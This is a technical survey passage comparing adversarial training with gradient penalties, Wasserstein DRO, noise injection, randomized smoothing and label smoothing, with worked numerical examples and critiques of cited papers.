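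A neural network has no single weight vector whose norm could enter a formula. For small changes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes its place. A Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y) + ∇ₓℓ·δ + R

where R is the remainder. If R is negligible, the attack only has to maximise ∇ₓℓ·δ, and by the definition of the dual norm the maximum is ε‖∇ₓℓ‖∗. The adversarial objective then becomes approximately

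(1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)‖∗]

For logistic regression the input gradient is the weight vector times the slope of the loss, up to sign. The slope is 1/(1 + e^margin), or 0.269 in the running example. The penalty is therefore 0.1 × 0.269 × 3 = 0.081, and the approximate loss is 0.394 where the exact one is 0.403. Other values of ε show how the three objectives relate, with ϱ set equal to ε:

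| ε | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Wasserstein-1 DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3213 | 0.3214 | 0.3433 |
| 0.1 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.613 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.974 | 1.813 |

The gradient penalty and adversarial training agree to first order, but Wasserstein-1 DRO differs from both. As ε shrinks, the extra loss approaches 0.807ε under the gradient penalty and adversarial training, while under Wasserstein-1 DRO it is always 3ε. Over a whole dataset, the gradient penalty multiplies ε‖w‖∗ by the average slope of the loss at the recorded examples, while Wasserstein-1 DRO multiplies it by the steepest slope that the loss approaches anywhere. This is because an adversary with a separate limit for each example has to take that example's slope as it is, while one with a shared budget can seek out the steepest slope.

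The gradient penalty approximates adversarial training closely when the remainder R is small. If the input gradient changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, then R is at most L/2 times the squared ℓ2 length of δ. An ℓ∞ change of size ε over d coordinates can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, which makes the bound Ldε²/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the bound is about 1.5L at the common limit of ε = 8/255, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The expansion can therefore be inaccurate even for changes too small to see.

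In a ReLU network no such L exists, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Between those switches the logits are linear in the input, and only the curvature of the cross-entropy contributes to R. A larger change crosses more switches, so the gradient at the recorded input becomes a poorer guide. Mądry and colleagues observed in their experiments that, as the permitted size grew, the changes PGD found aligned less and less with the original gradient, and some pointed against it.

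Penalties on the input gradient are older than adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced one in 1991 to improve generalisation, and several teams later tried it as a defence against adversarial attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes the results up to then as mixed and not competitive with multi-step adversarial training. This may be because a multi-step attack accounts for the curvature of the loss, while the penalty uses only the gradient at the starting point.

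A single attack step lies between the two. Shaham and colleagues find the change that maximises the linear approximation, then train on the true loss at the changed input. With an ℓ1 limit, changing one pixel was sometimes enough to fool a network. They tested MNIST networks on 1,203 adversarial images, all of which an ordinary network misclassified. Training with the ℓ1 step raised accuracy on these images to 34%, the ℓ2 step to 77% and the ℓ∞ step to 80%. Accuracy on unaltered test images also rose slightly, from 99.09% to between 99.16% and 99.33%. The adversarial images targeted the ordinary network, so the test was easier than a fresh attack on each retrained network.

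#### DataGrad

An early attempt to unify these methods came from Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*. Their framework, DataGrad, adds a penalty of strength λ on the input gradient. Training with such a penalty normally requires second derivatives, taken once with respect to the inputs and once with respect to the weights. DataGrad estimates them from two ordinary gradients. For an ℓ1 penalty, it first forms x̂ = x + φ sign(∇ₓℓ) with a small constant φ, which is exactly the fast gradient sign example of size φ. It then updates the weights with

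(1 − λ/φ) ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x, y) + (λ/φ) ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x̂, y)

If λ = φ, the first term disappears and the network trains only on adversarial examples. If λ = φ/2, the update weights ordinary and adversarial examples equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. Ororbia and colleagues conclude that these and several other methods are instances of DataGrad. On MNIST, networks trained with DataGrad did better on both original and adversarial images than networks with ordinary ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalties on the weights.

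The link is first-order agreement, which is weaker than "instances" suggests. The update equals the gradient of the penalised loss only as φ approaches zero, while adversarial training uses φ = ε, which need not be small. In the running example at ε = 0.1, the gradient with respect to the weights is (−0.299, −0.365) for adversarial training and (−0.301, −0.355) for the penalised loss.

Ororbia and colleagues also argue that earlier methods that limit the size of the input change only approximate their objectives, because they ignore how the worst-case change depends on the weights. With a fixed limit, however, the ignored term is zero at a unique maximum, for the reason given above for PGD. The worst-case update is therefore exact for its objective if the attack finds that maximum, while the gradient penalty only approximates that objective.

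### Least squares at small radius

Least squares shows precisely when the gradient penalty breaks down. Let r = w·x − y be the prediction error on an example. A change of size ε can push the prediction a further ε‖w‖∗ from the label, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖w‖∗)². Averaged over the data, this is

mean of r² + 2ε‖w‖∗ × (mean of |r|) + ε²‖w‖∗²

The middle term is the gradient penalty, since the input gradient of the squared error is 2rw. It outweighs the last term when ε is small enough, but the threshold depends on how well the model fits. With ‖w‖∗ = 3 and a mean absolute error of 0.1, the last term is larger once ε exceeds 0.067. If the model fits every training example exactly, the middle term is zero for any ε. Penalizing the gradient at the training inputs then adds nothing, even if the weights are large and the model changes rapidly around those inputs, while adversarial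 training still adds ε²‖w‖∗².

Shared budgets again lead to different objectives. Suppose that the adversary must keep the mean squared size of all changes at or below ε², a Wasserstein-2 budget. The best strategy is to move each example in proportion to its error, and the worst case is

(√(mean of r²) + ε‖w‖∗)²

The middle term now contains the root-mean-square error instead of the mean absolute error, so large errors count for more. Under a Wasserstein-1 budget, the worst case is infinite for any non-zero weights, because the squared error has unbounded slope and moving an ever smaller share of probability ever farther away raises the expected loss without limit. The regularisation result for Wasserstein-1 DRO therefore needs a loss with bounded slope, such as the hinge or logistic loss.

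### A limit for each example or a price for all

Adversarial training corresponds to an ∞-Wasserstein ball. For Wasserstein distances of finite order p, which limit an average, Liu and colleagues use the dual form of the worst expected loss,

min over τ ≥ 0 of τϱᵖ + the average over examples of max over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − τ × cost(xᵢ, z)]

Here τ sets the penalty on movement, and it is the same for every example. The adversary moves each example until moving it further would add more to the penalty than to the loss, so most of the movement goes to the examples whose loss rises fastest. Liu and colleagues point out that this dual does not apply when p is infinite. Each example then has its own hard limit, and movement that one example doesn't use can't be transferred to another.

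Sinha and colleagues keep the price and drop the limit. They choose τ in advance and train on

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of [ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ) − τ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂²]

With the weights of the running example and τ = 2, the adversary moves an example with margin 1 by 0.21. It moves a badly misclassified example with margin −5 by 0.56 and a confidently correct one with margin 5 by only 0.004. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit would move all three by the same ε.

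Penalizing movement of the input can make the inner maximum easy to find. Suppose the loss is smooth, so that the input gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If τ is larger than L, the penalty term curves downwards more strongly than the loss can curve upwards. The expression in brackets is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak that simple gradient ascent reaches quickly. In the running example L is 1.25, so τ = 2 is high enough. Sinha and colleagues prove that when τ is larger than L, training approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for stochastic gradient training. Each of their training runs took five to ten times as long as ERM, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

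The condition excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous. Sinha and colleagues recommend exponential linear units (ELUs) as a smooth alternative. The condition also limits how much robustness the method can provide, because a large penalty for moving data points keeps the adversary close to the recorded data.

The method also certifies a limit on the damage an attack can do. If an attack moves inputs from the true distribution by an average squared distance of at most ϱ, the worst expected loss is, with high probability, at most τϱ plus the penalised training loss plus a sampling error. A similar bound for a set of test examples needs no sampling term. It also covers attacks that move each input by at most √ϱ, since their average squared distance is at most ϱ. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling error may be too large for the first bound to be useful in security-critical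 applications.

On MNIST, with the penalty weight τ high enough to make the inner problem strongly concave on 98% of the training images, the penalised method and three versions of adversarial training with matching ℓ2 limits all reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under PGD attacks, the penalised method made the fewest errors of the four, but it did worse than networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks when the test attacks were large. Training against large attacks requires a low τ, at which the inner problem may have many peaks, and the method is then no more certain to find the worst change than PGD is.

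## Noise injection as an average over inputs

Noise injection replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with an average over random changes. With Gaussian noise the objective is

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(θ; xᵢ + ξ, yᵢ)]

where the entries of ξ are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The reference distribution therefore consists of Gaussian clouds, one around each observed input, and it is the only member of the ambiguity set.

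Training estimates the expectation with one new noise draw each time an example comes up. This gives the right gradient on average but needs many more passes over the data, a drawback that Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) note in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They also describe the effective target that the network learns under noise, which at each point is an average of the true target over nearby points, weighted by the noise density. Suppose the true target jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of a single input, and the data cover the area around the jump evenly. With σ = 0.1, the effective target is 0.16 at a distance of 0.1 before the jump and 0.84 at the same distance after it.

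### Linear least squares: an exact penalty

Let r = w·x − y be the prediction error of a linear model on one example. Noise turns it into r + w·ξ, and the expected squared error is

E[(r + w·ξ)²] = r² + 2r E[w·ξ] + E[(w·ξ)²]

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, products of different noise entries also average to zero, and each squared entry contributes σ²wⱼ². Over the whole dataset the objective is therefore

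mean of r² + σ²‖w‖₂²

which is the objective of ridge regression. The equality is exact for every w and every σ. Hanselle and colleagues prove it for models with an intercept, which the penalty leaves out. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise and the lack of correlation between its entries, so uniform noise with the same variance gives the same penalty.

The worst-case squared error has a term proportional to |r|, but the average over random noise does not, because the noise moves the prediction towards the label as often as away from it. The noise penalty is therefore the same whether the model fits an example well or badly.

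### Other losses: the second-order expansion

For a general loss, a Taylor expansion to second order gives

E[ℓ(θ; x + ξ, y)] ≈ ℓ(θ; x, y) + (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²ℓ/∂xⱼ²

The first-derivative terms cancel in the average, so the curvature of the loss determines how much the noise adds. In the running example, the second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is s(1 − s) = 0.197, where s = 0.269 is the steepness of the loss at margin 1. Multiplying by the squared length of the weights, which is 5, gives 0.983. Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore adds σ²/2 × 0.983 = 0.005 × 0.983 = 0.0049. This raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.318, compared with 0.403 under adversarial training with ε = 0.1.

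The two methods also put their pressure on different examples:

| Margin | Increase under noise, σ = 0.1 | Increase under attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0002 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.0049 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0023 |

The logistic loss is almost a straight line far on the wrong side of the boundary, so the effects of random pushes in opposite directions nearly cancel there. Noise therefore matters most for examples close to the boundary, while an attack adds most to the loss of examples that the model already gets badly wrong.

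### Bishop's result

Let f(x) now be the output of a network, t the target and (f − t)² the loss. The second-order term splits into two parts:

σ²‖∇f‖₂² + σ²(f − t)Δf

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and Δf is the sum of the output's second derivatives. The first part penalises steep functions. Penalties like this, on the size of a function's derivatives, are called Tikhonov regularisation. The second part, the curvature term, has no lower limit, so the formula can't be used as a training objective. For example, if the output is 0.5 above the target, the term decreases without limit as the function bends down more sharply at that point.

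Bishop showed that the curvature term drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the best possible f(x) is the average target among examples with input x. Small noise shifts this optimum by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the targets, the curvature term contains the gap between f(x) and the average target, multiplied by another σ², so at the optimum it is of order σ⁴ and negligible next to the gradient penalty. Individual errors may still be large, as long as they average out at each input. (Bishop's printed formula for squared error gives the curvature term half the weight shown here, apparently a slip, which makes no difference once the term is gone.)

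The argument assumes small noise, plentiful data and a model flexible enough to reach the average target. If the model is too rigid, a systematic gap remains between its output and that target, and the curvature term stays. Even when the assumptions hold, the result applies only to the trained model. Away from the minimum, training with noise and training with the gradient penalty can have quite different losses. ReLU networks cause a further problem because a ReLU has no second derivative at the point where it switches on. If its input is exactly at that point and the noise gives the input a standard deviation of τ, the average output rises by about 0.4τ, which is proportional to the noise rather than its square.

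For two-class cross-entropy, with p the predicted probability of class +1, the same reasoning leaves the penalty

σ²‖∇p‖₂² / (2p(1 − p))

In logistic regression the discarded terms cancel exactly for any weights, so the formula again gives 0.0049 for the running example. Bishop suggests minimising the penalised loss directly as an alternative to adding noise. Another option is to train without noise, then correct the weights once using the second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights.

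### Why random noise is a weak attacker

The noise term grows with σ² and the worst-case term with ε, so the ratio of the worst-case term to the noise term increases as σ and ε shrink together. In the running example, an attack adds 18 times as much loss as noise when σ = ε = 0.1, and 166 times as much when both are 0.01.

The number of inputs matters even more. For a linear score with d inputs and a weight vector w whose entries all have absolute value m, the contributions of the inputs partly cancel under noise, and the change in the score has a standard deviation of σm√d. An ℓ∞ attack gives all the contributions the same sign and changes the score by εmd. With σ = ε, the attack is stronger by a factor of √d. This is because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to w. The choice of norm is not the reason, since the noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about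 σ√d, and an attack of that length along w would also change the score by σmd.

The next table keeps the ℓ2 norm of the weights at 5 and the margin at 1, with σ = ε = 8/255.

| Number of inputs | Standard deviation of the change under noise | Change under the worst attack | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 0.157 | 4.39 | −3.39 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.157 | 8.69 | −7.69 |

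In the last row, noise flips the prediction about once in ten billion draws and raises the average loss from 0.313 to 0.316. The attack flips it every time and raises the loss to 7.69. Increasing the noise to match the attack isn't practical. To typically move the score as far as the attack does, the noise would need σ = 1.74 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would destroy the image. Noise injection and adversarial training therefore rank no higher than "similar in effect" on the scale of equivalence.

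*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a comparison of training methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same standard network. Training with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel gave 94.17% accuracy on unmodified images but 0% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. PGD training gave 83.83% on unmodified images and 46.34% under AutoAttack.

They also found that adversarial training protects against random noise as a side effect. Among images that each network classified correctly without noise, the PGD-trained network still got 99.63% right under uniform noise of size 0.03, and the noise-trained network got 99.12%. At size 0.12, the figures were 94.85% and 70.48%. These figures exclude images that a network misclassifies without noise, and the PGD-trained network has far more of those. Multiplying by ordinary accuracy gives about 83.5% for PGD training and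 93.3% for noise training at size 0.03, and 79.5% and 66.4% at size 0.12. Noise training is therefore better for noise of the size used in training, and adversarial training is better for much larger noise.

### Probabilistically robust learning

Some applications need more than good average behaviour under noise but can tolerate rare failures. For these, *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) replaces the worst loss with a quantile. The method uses a chosen distribution over perturbations, usually uniform within the permitted limit, and a chosen fraction ρ to ignore. The quantile at an example is the smallest number u such that at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations give a loss above u.

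In the running example, with uniform noise of up to 0.1 on each coordinate, it comes to the following.

| Ignored fraction ρ | Loss that counts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.403 |
| 0.01 | 0.390 |
| 0.1 | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 |

Setting ρ = 0 excludes only perturbations with zero probability, and in this example the result equals the adversarial loss. Setting ρ = 1/2 gives the average loss only if the loss has the same mean and median. Robey and colleagues say symmetric noise is sufficient, but the noise in this example is symmetric, and ρ = 1/2 gives 0.313 while the average is 0.315.

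A quantile is hard to optimise, so the training algorithm uses an upper bound called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. For each example, the algorithm draws a set of random perturbations, estimates the loss threshold that marks the worst fraction ρ, and lowers the losses above it. CVaR equals the average loss at ρ = 1 and approaches the worst-case loss as ρ approaches 0, but the algorithm then trains on the perturbations that the quantile leaves out.

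On CIFAR-10 the method reached 93.82% ordinary accuracy. For 88.55% of test images, the network was right on at least 99% of random perturbations, compared with 79.17% for ERM and 82.90% for the best adversarial training method in the comparison. Under a PGD attack its accuracy was 0.71%. An attacker needs only one harmful perturbation, which can come from the small fraction that the method ignores.

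Zhang and colleagues got different results for CVaR training, with 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under AutoAttack. This drop suggests gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks miss nearby misclassified inputs because the gradients are uninformative. CVaR training also took 61 seconds per pass over the data, twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had claimed that it needed considerably less computation than adversarial training.

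Robey and colleagues also argue theoretically that adversarial training is too conservative. For linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes, they prove that the lowest probabilistically robust error exceeds the lowest ordinary error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above 0. At ρ = 0 the gap doesn't vanish. The dimension argument explains both facts. If nearly all random perturbations leave the score almost unchanged, protecting against nearly all of them adds almost no error, but it also gives correspondingly little protection against an attacker.

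In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) found that a classifier can also misclassify a training example and still have zero loss. The quantile depends only on the perturbed points, and under a continuous distribution the recorded input itself has probability zero. The classifier can therefore be wrong in a thin spike around the input, provided that it classifies most nearby points correctly. For the same reason, no value of ρ turns the original objective, or its CVaR version for classification errors, into ordinary risk. To fix this, they take the larger of the ordinary loss and the probabilistic loss at each example. With the CVaR version of the probabilistic loss, they prove that the corrected objective connects ordinary training with adversarial training. Its lowest value approaches that of adversarial training as ρ shrinks, but the classifiers themselves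 converge only under extra conditions on the perturbation distribution.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains a network by raising a lower bound on its probability of staying correct under Gaussian noise. This bound equals a constant minus a multiple of the average loss under that noise, so maximising the exact bound is the same as training with noise injection. The paper describes this as a scaled form of adversarial training. The method estimates the average loss by drawing adversarial examples and giving the most harmful ones the least weight, to correct for having sought them out. This estimate becomes exact only as the number of samples grows, so with a few samples per image the updates can still resemble those of adversarial training.

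### Randomised smoothing: from noise to a guarantee

Noise can give a guarantee against the worst case after all, if it is present when the network makes its predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, applies f to each and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

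R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

Moving x by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ. The proof rests on the worst case: among all classifiers that give the answer with probability p at x, the probability falls most for a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. For a linear classifier, smoothing changes no predictions and R is the true distance to the boundary. In the running example with σ = 0.1, p is 0.999996 and R is 0.447, which is the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

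The guarantee covers the averaged classifier g, not the underlying network f. A network trained with noise but used without it can still misclassify a narrow region of inputs close to any image. Averaging over noisy copies of the image makes such a region harmless because hardly any of the copies fall inside it.

The theorem holds however f was trained, but without noise in training p is usually too low to be useful. In high dimensions, almost every noisy copy lies far from the original, in a region that ordinary training data don't reach. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for smoothing with uniform noise on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, it certified 69.8% of images correctly when training had included noise and 10.2% when it had not, which is close to the 10% that a classifier would score by always predicting the same class.

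For a deep network, nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

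### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a method by Carlini and colleagues in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes the noise before a large pretrained network classifies the image. Little noise gives high accuracy at small radii, but only heavy noise can certify large ones, so the paper's own method uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified radius, and the second network certifies that it is.

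| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The second row contains a zero because, with 10,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.2σ, or 1.6. Choosing σ for each image lets one system cover the whole range, but at every radius in the table one of the fixed values does better. Choosing σ this way also raised the time per certificate on CIFAR-10 from 14 to 23 seconds.

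These radii are small by the standards of adversarial training. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 limits each change to about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly allows every value to change by up to 8 levels.

*LipNeXt* (2026) raises two other objections to smoothing. Smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability, which the paper considers unacceptable where security is critical, and each one needs thousands of passes through the network. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast the network's output can change, which gives certificates without randomness, and extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. Laplace-bridged smoothing keeps the noise but replaces most of the sampling with a formula, making certification nearly ten times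 faster. The formula treats the network as linear near each input, so the certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

Smoothing also works better with adversarial training. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacked the smoothed classifier during training and certified more images than noise training alone at every radius tested. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), adversarial training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 percentage points at a radius of 0.05 and by 10.7 points at 0.10. At 0.20, the model certified no images with or without adversarial training.

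## Label smoothing as uncertainty about labels

In label smoothing, the target q in the cross-entropy loss is a mixture,

q = (1 − α) × (one-hot label) + α × q′

where q′ is some distribution over the K classes. In the K convention q′ is uniform over all classes, and in the K−1 convention it is uniform over the wrong ones. Other choices of q′ give other versions of the method, including one with an adversary who picks the label.

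### A linear penalty on logit gaps

Goibert and Dohmatob prove that smoothing adds a simple penalty to the ordinary loss. Softmax makes log pₖ equal to zₖ minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the same for every class. Since the entries of q add up to 1,

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ qₖzₖ

With a one-hot label the last sum is just z_y, the logit of the recorded class. Putting in the mixture for q therefore gives

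smoothed loss = ordinary loss + α(z_y − Σₖ q′ₖzₖ)

The penalty is exactly α times the gap between the recorded class's logit and the average logit under q′. The sign is positive, so training discourages large gaps. Goibert and Dohmatob give the same sign in their theorem and in their corollary for the adversarial version. Their summary table reverses the sign for three of the four versions they consider, which would make training reward large gaps.

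In the running example the logits are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. At α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.363. With two classes the penalty is always α/2 times the margin.

A linear penalty becomes negative when the recorded class has a below-average logit. With the same weights, the input (−1, 0) and the label +1 give a margin of −2. Smoothing lowers the loss on this misclassified example from 2.127 to 2.027, while adversarial training with ε = 0.1 raises it to 2.396. Goibert and Dohmatob write that smoothing penalises very badly classified points more than ordinary training does, but their theorem implies the opposite. Smoothing also weakens the gradient that corrects the mistake. At this margin, the loss falls by 0.88 per unit of extra margin in ordinary training, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.91 with adversarial training.

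The discount makes sense if some labels are wrong. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) connect smoothing to loss correction, a family of methods that adjust the loss to allow for label errors. Yet smoothing would seem to make noisy labels worse, because it acts like replacing labels at random, with probability α in the K convention. If a fifth of the labels are already random, smoothing with α = 0.1 raises the share to 28%.

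### Worst, fixed and best labels

The total-variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance from a one-hot label to another distribution q is the probability that q takes away from the recorded class. Goibert and Dohmatob define an ambiguity set that contains every target q within total-variation distance α of the recorded label, which means every q that gives the recorded class a probability of at least 1 − α. The limit applies to each example separately, as in adversarial training.

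Within this set q′ can be any distribution. The penalty is linear in q′, so its highest and lowest values occur when q′ puts everything on a single class:

- The worst case puts it on the class with the lowest logit, and the penalty is α(z_y − minₖ zₖ). Goibert and Dohmatob call this adversarial label smoothing.
- Standard smoothing fixes a uniform q′ before training, so no rule is needed.
- The best case puts it on the class with the highest logit, and the penalty is α(z_y − maxₖ zₖ), which is never positive.

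Finding the worst label takes one pass over the K logits, so adversarial label smoothing needs no attack steps and takes about as much compute as ordinary training. The losses at α = 0.1 are as follows.

| Training method | Margin 1 | Margin −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.313 | 2.127 |
| Standard smoothing | 0.363 | 2.027 |
| Worst-case label | 0.413 | 2.127 |
| Best-case label | 0.313 | 1.927 |
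| Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 | 0.403 | 2.396 |

At margin −2 the recorded class already has the lowest logit, so an adversary can do no better than leave the label alone. The formula for the worst label in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) covers this case. The formula of Hanselle and colleagues always moves α to a wrong class, so it fails when the recorded class is the least likely. At margin −2 it gives a loss of 1.927, which is the best case rather than the worst.

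The two-class K−1 convention behaves similarly. Its loss is 0.413 when the prediction is right, which matches the worst case, and 1.927 when the prediction is wrong, which matches the best case.

Goibert and Dohmatob describe adversarial label smoothing as the label version of adversarial training, but it adds most to the loss where the model is confident and right, while adversarial training adds most where the model is already wrong. At a margin of 5, the worst label change adds 0.5 to the loss and the worst input change adds 0.0023. At a margin of −5, the worst label change adds nothing and the worst input change adds 0.298.

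With more classes, q′ can lie between these extremes. Boltzmann label smoothing, also from Goibert and Dohmatob, spreads α over the wrong classes and favours those with low logits. A temperature controls how strongly it favours them, from putting all of α on the wrong class with the lowest logit to spreading it uniformly. Their second-best label smoothing gives all of α to the wrong class with the highest logit, so it penalises the true class's lead over that class. When the prediction is wrong, that class has the highest logit of all, and the target is the same as the best-case label.

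The uniform penalty can also be zero when the model's answer is wrong. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 if the recorded class is the first and −0.1 if it is the third. If the recorded class is the second, the model wrongly picks the first, but the penalty is zero because the second logit equals the average.

### The margin with the lowest loss

The ordinary logistic loss keeps falling as the margin m grows. With smoothing it becomes log(1 + e^(−m)) + αm/2, which has a minimum where 1/(1 + e^m) = α/2. Solving for m gives

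m = log(2/α − 1)

or 2.94 at α = 0.1. The predicted probability there is 0.95, the same as the smoothed target. With K classes, the lowest loss occurs when the recorded class's logit exceeds each of the others by log(1 + K(1 − α)/α). At α = 0.1 this gap is 4.51 for ten classes and 9.11 for a thousand.

Suppose again that the running example is the only training example and that training can only multiply the model's weights by a factor c. With label smoothing, training stops at c = 2.94. Adversarial training can't single out this value at any ε, for the same reason it couldn't single out c ≈ 0.85 earlier. The two methods therefore have different families of solutions, even for a linear model with one example.

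With the worst-case label, the loss is lowest at m = log(1/α − 1), or 2.20, where the predicted probability is 0.90. With the best-case label, a correct prediction carries no penalty, so the loss keeps falling as it does in ordinary training and has no minimum.

For more than two classes, the worst-case rule leads back to a uniform spread of probability. In *A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing*, Kurihara, Yamakawa and Izunaga (2026) study how to estimate category probabilities when some categories never appear in the sample. They prove that minimising the worst-case cross-entropy over an ambiguity set selects the set's highest-entropy, or most evenly spread, member. The set must be compact and convex, and at least one member must give every category a positive probability.

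If each target must give the recorded class at least 1 − α, the most evenly spread allowed target gives it exactly 1 − α and each wrong class α/(K−1), which is the target of standard smoothing in the K−1 convention. A model flexible enough to fit each input separately would therefore make the same predictions under adversarial label smoothing and under K−1 smoothing with the same α, provided that no input appears with two different labels. The two penalties can lead to different results for a less flexible model, because it has to fit some examples less closely to fit others better. Once α reaches (K−1)/K, the allowed targets include the uniform distribution, and the worst-case rule makes the model give every class the same probability.

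Kurihara and colleagues also rewrite worst-case training over a norm ball as ordinary cross-entropy plus a dual-norm penalty on the log-probabilities. In the total-variation case, the penalty is α times the gap between the highest and lowest logits. The two problems have the same solutions and minimum, but their losses differ when the recorded class doesn't have the highest logit. The penalty is then larger than the true worst-case increase in loss, because it is calculated as if an adversary could take probability away from a class that has none.

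Uniform smoothing also treats all wrong classes the same. Kurihara and colleagues propose an alternative where moving probability between similar categories counts as a smaller change. The label for a cat image could then give more probability to "dog" than to "truck".

Wang and Chau combine the worst and best cases in a network with two output layers on a shared body. One layer is trained on worst-case labels and the other on best-case labels, and the distance between their outputs measures uncertainty about the label. When both layers fit a training example perfectly, the worst-case layer gives the recorded class a probability of 1 − α and the best-case layer gives it a probability approaching 1. The distance then approaches α, so for such an example it mostly reflects how much doubt was put into the label before training.

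### Is the best case label relaxation?

*From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2021) objects that a smoothed target is still one precise distribution and may bias the model. Label relaxation, the proposed alternative, replaces that target with the set of all distributions that give the recorded class a probability of at least 1 − α. The loss is zero if the prediction is in the set, and otherwise it is the KL divergence from the closest target in the set to the prediction.

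The closest target gives 1 − α to the recorded class and divides the rest among the other classes in proportion to the model's own probabilities. The loss therefore depends only on p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded class. If p is below 1 − α, it is

(1 − α) log((1 − α)/p) + α log(α/(1 − p))

and otherwise it is zero.

Hanselle and colleagues state that the best-case rule over this set "exactly recovers" label relaxation. The set and the rule are right, but their proof uses expected cross-entropy as the loss, which can give a different value from label relaxation. If p = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the best label for cross-entropy is the original one-hot label, and the loss is −log 0.95 = 0.051. Label relaxation gives 0, because p is above 1 − α = 0.9. In the running example, cross-entropy gives 0.313 and label relaxation gives 0.088.

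The difference also affects training, because best-case cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the margin grows, whereas label relaxation stops decreasing once the margin reaches 2.20. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that the relaxation loss is convex, which makes it practical to minimise. Best-case cross-entropy is not convex. With two classes and α = 0.1, its slope falls from −0.4 to −0.5 as the margin increases past zero, but the slope of a convex function never decreases.

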